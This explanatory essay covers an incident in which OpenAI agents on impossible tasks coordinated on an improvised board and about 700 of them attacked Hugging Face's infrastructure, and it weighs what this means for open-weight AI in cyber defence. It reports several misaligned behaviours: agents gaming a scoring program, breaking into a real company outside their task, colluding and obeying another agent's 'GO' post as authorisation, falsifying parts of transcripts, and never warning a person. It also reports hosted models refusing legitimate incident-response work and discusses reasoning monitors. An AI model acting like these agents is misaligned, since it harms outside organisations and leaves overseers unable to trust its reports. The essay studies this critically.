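Others have credited the open model, GLM-5.2, with more than Hugging Face did. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) credits it with detecting the attack, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* with helping to "contain the intrusion". Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that open models were used "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the logs. It doesn't name the model behind the monitoring system, and it says the company closed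 the flaws but doesn't credit any AI with helping. According to Lee, the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

OpenAI's announcement goes a little further, crediting Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity. Hugging Face may also have used open models for repairs that it hasn't described. But on the published evidence, Zuckerberg credited AI with repairs when it had helped investigate the attack. This matters because his claim about cybersecurity depends on AI repairing systems, and this case provides no evidence of that.

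### Why hundreds of agents joined in

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control them, published a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received more than a thousand complete transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI limited the inquiry mostly to 7–13 July and could remove non-public information, but the investigators reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked.

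They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. So they worked together to learn how the scoring worked, and attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. The scoring program did not check transcripts, and the attack did not raise their scores.

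One agent became an organiser and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had other agents find volunteers that were nearly out of time and recruit them for experiments likely to ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Of 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

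OpenAI describes one agent that needed little persuasion to resume the attack. It had stopped because Hugging Face was a real company and not part of the exercise. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Others argued against particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any agent that warned a person.

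The 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to how AIs behave in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and already trying to cheat. The agents' setting also mattered. In a test OpenAI created after the attack, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but anyone running a downloaded model can choose its instructions.

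### How the five premises fared

**Parity.** The attackers had the better AI. An unreleased OpenAI model drove most of the attack, and GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read a log of the attack, which is much easier than inventing the attack. The gap would have mattered more if it had needed GLM-5.2 to find the unknown flaws in its systems before the agents did. Hugging Face also had access to hosted models that were probably closer to the attackers' level, but they refused much of the work.

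**Resource advantage.** Most of the world's computing power had no part in the defence. Hugging Face had its own machines, specialist staff and outside investigators, and still took a few days to notice hundreds of agents working together. A reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations would be helpless without an expensive server. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. A hospital could perhaps afford those, but it would also need someone who could ask the model the right questions and check its answers.

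**Defensive advantage.** The defence partly succeeded. The agents used flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about and moved through its clusters for about two days, but the company found and removed the agents and kept its public models intact. But the attack seems to have been running down. By the morning of 12 July, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack had produced little useful for cheating. The case therefore can't show whether Hugging Face would have coped with an attacker that kept going.

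GLM-5.2 did what Hugging Face asked, but this was an easy test of its loyalty because it read records of the attack and had no chance to bargain with the agents that carried it out. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is more worrying because they cooperated against their instructions with no way to verify one another's promises. If a hospital's defending AI could read a board like theirs, a message posing as an order might win it over too. Only a small minority of the agents objected, and most of the objectors OpenAI describes walked away or argued instead of trying to stop the others.

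**Freedom to act.** Both Hugging Face and OpenAI ran into this problem. Hugging Face's hosted models wouldn't do the work. OpenAI had built monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had by then used hindsight to improve the monitors. This is the strongest evidence in the case that AI can catch AI in time, but it concerns a company monitoring its own agents, which doesn't require publishing any weights.

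### Rival lessons

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Nvidia argued that defenders who can't run advanced AI themselves will have limited options when speed matters most.

The facts give advocates a better argument than the story about patching. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If nobody but OpenAI had been able to watch those agents, the attack might have lasted longer, and the public might have heard much less about it. That is a good reason to want many capable defenders independent of the company whose AI goes wrong. But the advantage came from independent monitoring, and the case for downloadable models is narrower. It rests mainly on the refusals, since Hugging Face could have done the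 same analysis on a hosted model that would cooperate.

Critics of open weights have to accept that the rogue agents came from OpenAI, a closed laboratory whose control over its weights did not prevent the attack. But they can point out that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, which nobody could do to a model that people had already downloaded. Criminals won't add monitors to the models they run, and OpenAI warns that people may deliberately use other models for attacks once those models reach comparable abilities. It expects many to do so soon, including open ones.

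Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The agents were far from the kind of AI that Alexander expects to give no warning. As far as Wijk and colleagues could see, the agents wanted to fool the scoring program and never discussed hiding from people. Still, they falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, all on a small scale. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers could use the same skill, which would make its transcripts less reliable for defenders.

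Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and said the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. One of his readers answered that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. If the reader is right, the case also weakens LeCun's comparison with police, since the police need a law that covers the offence. With a closed laboratory there is at least a known company to sue or regulate, whereas the operator of a downloaded model may never be found.

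METR has called for independent investigators to establish the root causes of such incidents, including whether a particular training run encouraged the behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators see and publish.

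### Have providers made room for defenders?

As of October 2026, providers had exempted defenders they had vetted but still restricted everyone else. After Hugging Face had contained the attack, OpenAI admitted the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, and invited others to apply.

Anthropic, whose models had refused the work, went further on 6 October with *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets out three levels of access with progressively fewer blocks. Its general models still "block most cyber work". The first level, Defense Access, is open to businesses, non-profits and public bodies that protect their own systems, which would include many hospitals. Anthropic's help page, *Real time cyber safeguards*, lists incident response among the permitted uses, so the programme covers the work Hugging Face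 needed.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to carry out simulated attacks. Without special access, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, for teams with permission to attack the systems they test, they blocked none, and Claude completed 34. The test doesn't show how often a defender with Defense Access would still be refused when analysing a real attack. Some refusals are likely, because attack logs and attack plans contain much the same code.

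Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. A hospital that applies in advance should be ready, but one that applies on the morning of an attack might wait about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Anthropic also generally requires customers to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some approved customers are exempt, and Anthropic has promised a version that lets companies store the data themselves. Without one of these arrangements, a hospital that uses the hosted model has to send its attacker's data, and perhaps its own passwords, to another company. If it runs an open model on its own machines, it doesn't have to wait for approval or send the data elsewhere.

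Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance is the open-weight side's main response. It had 27 founding members, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, and more than 120 members by 4 August. Members have contributed tools and models, many of which predate the alliance. Nvidia offers software that limits what an agent can see and do. CrowdStrike is adapting a small Nvidia model to write the queries that investigators use to search security logs, and reports 96 per cent accuracy in its own tests. Most of the tools restrict, test or record agents, so they resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's ordinary defences more than a police force of good AIs. They would also be useful with closed models.

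The alliance has also drafted rules for learning from incidents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a proposal, published for comment by the Linux Foundation, to collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, tell the people affected, and publish advice on recurring failures. Such a system might have spread a warning in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet. But OpenAI would have had to recognise what it was seeing and report it, and Nvidia's list of partners doesn't include OpenAI.
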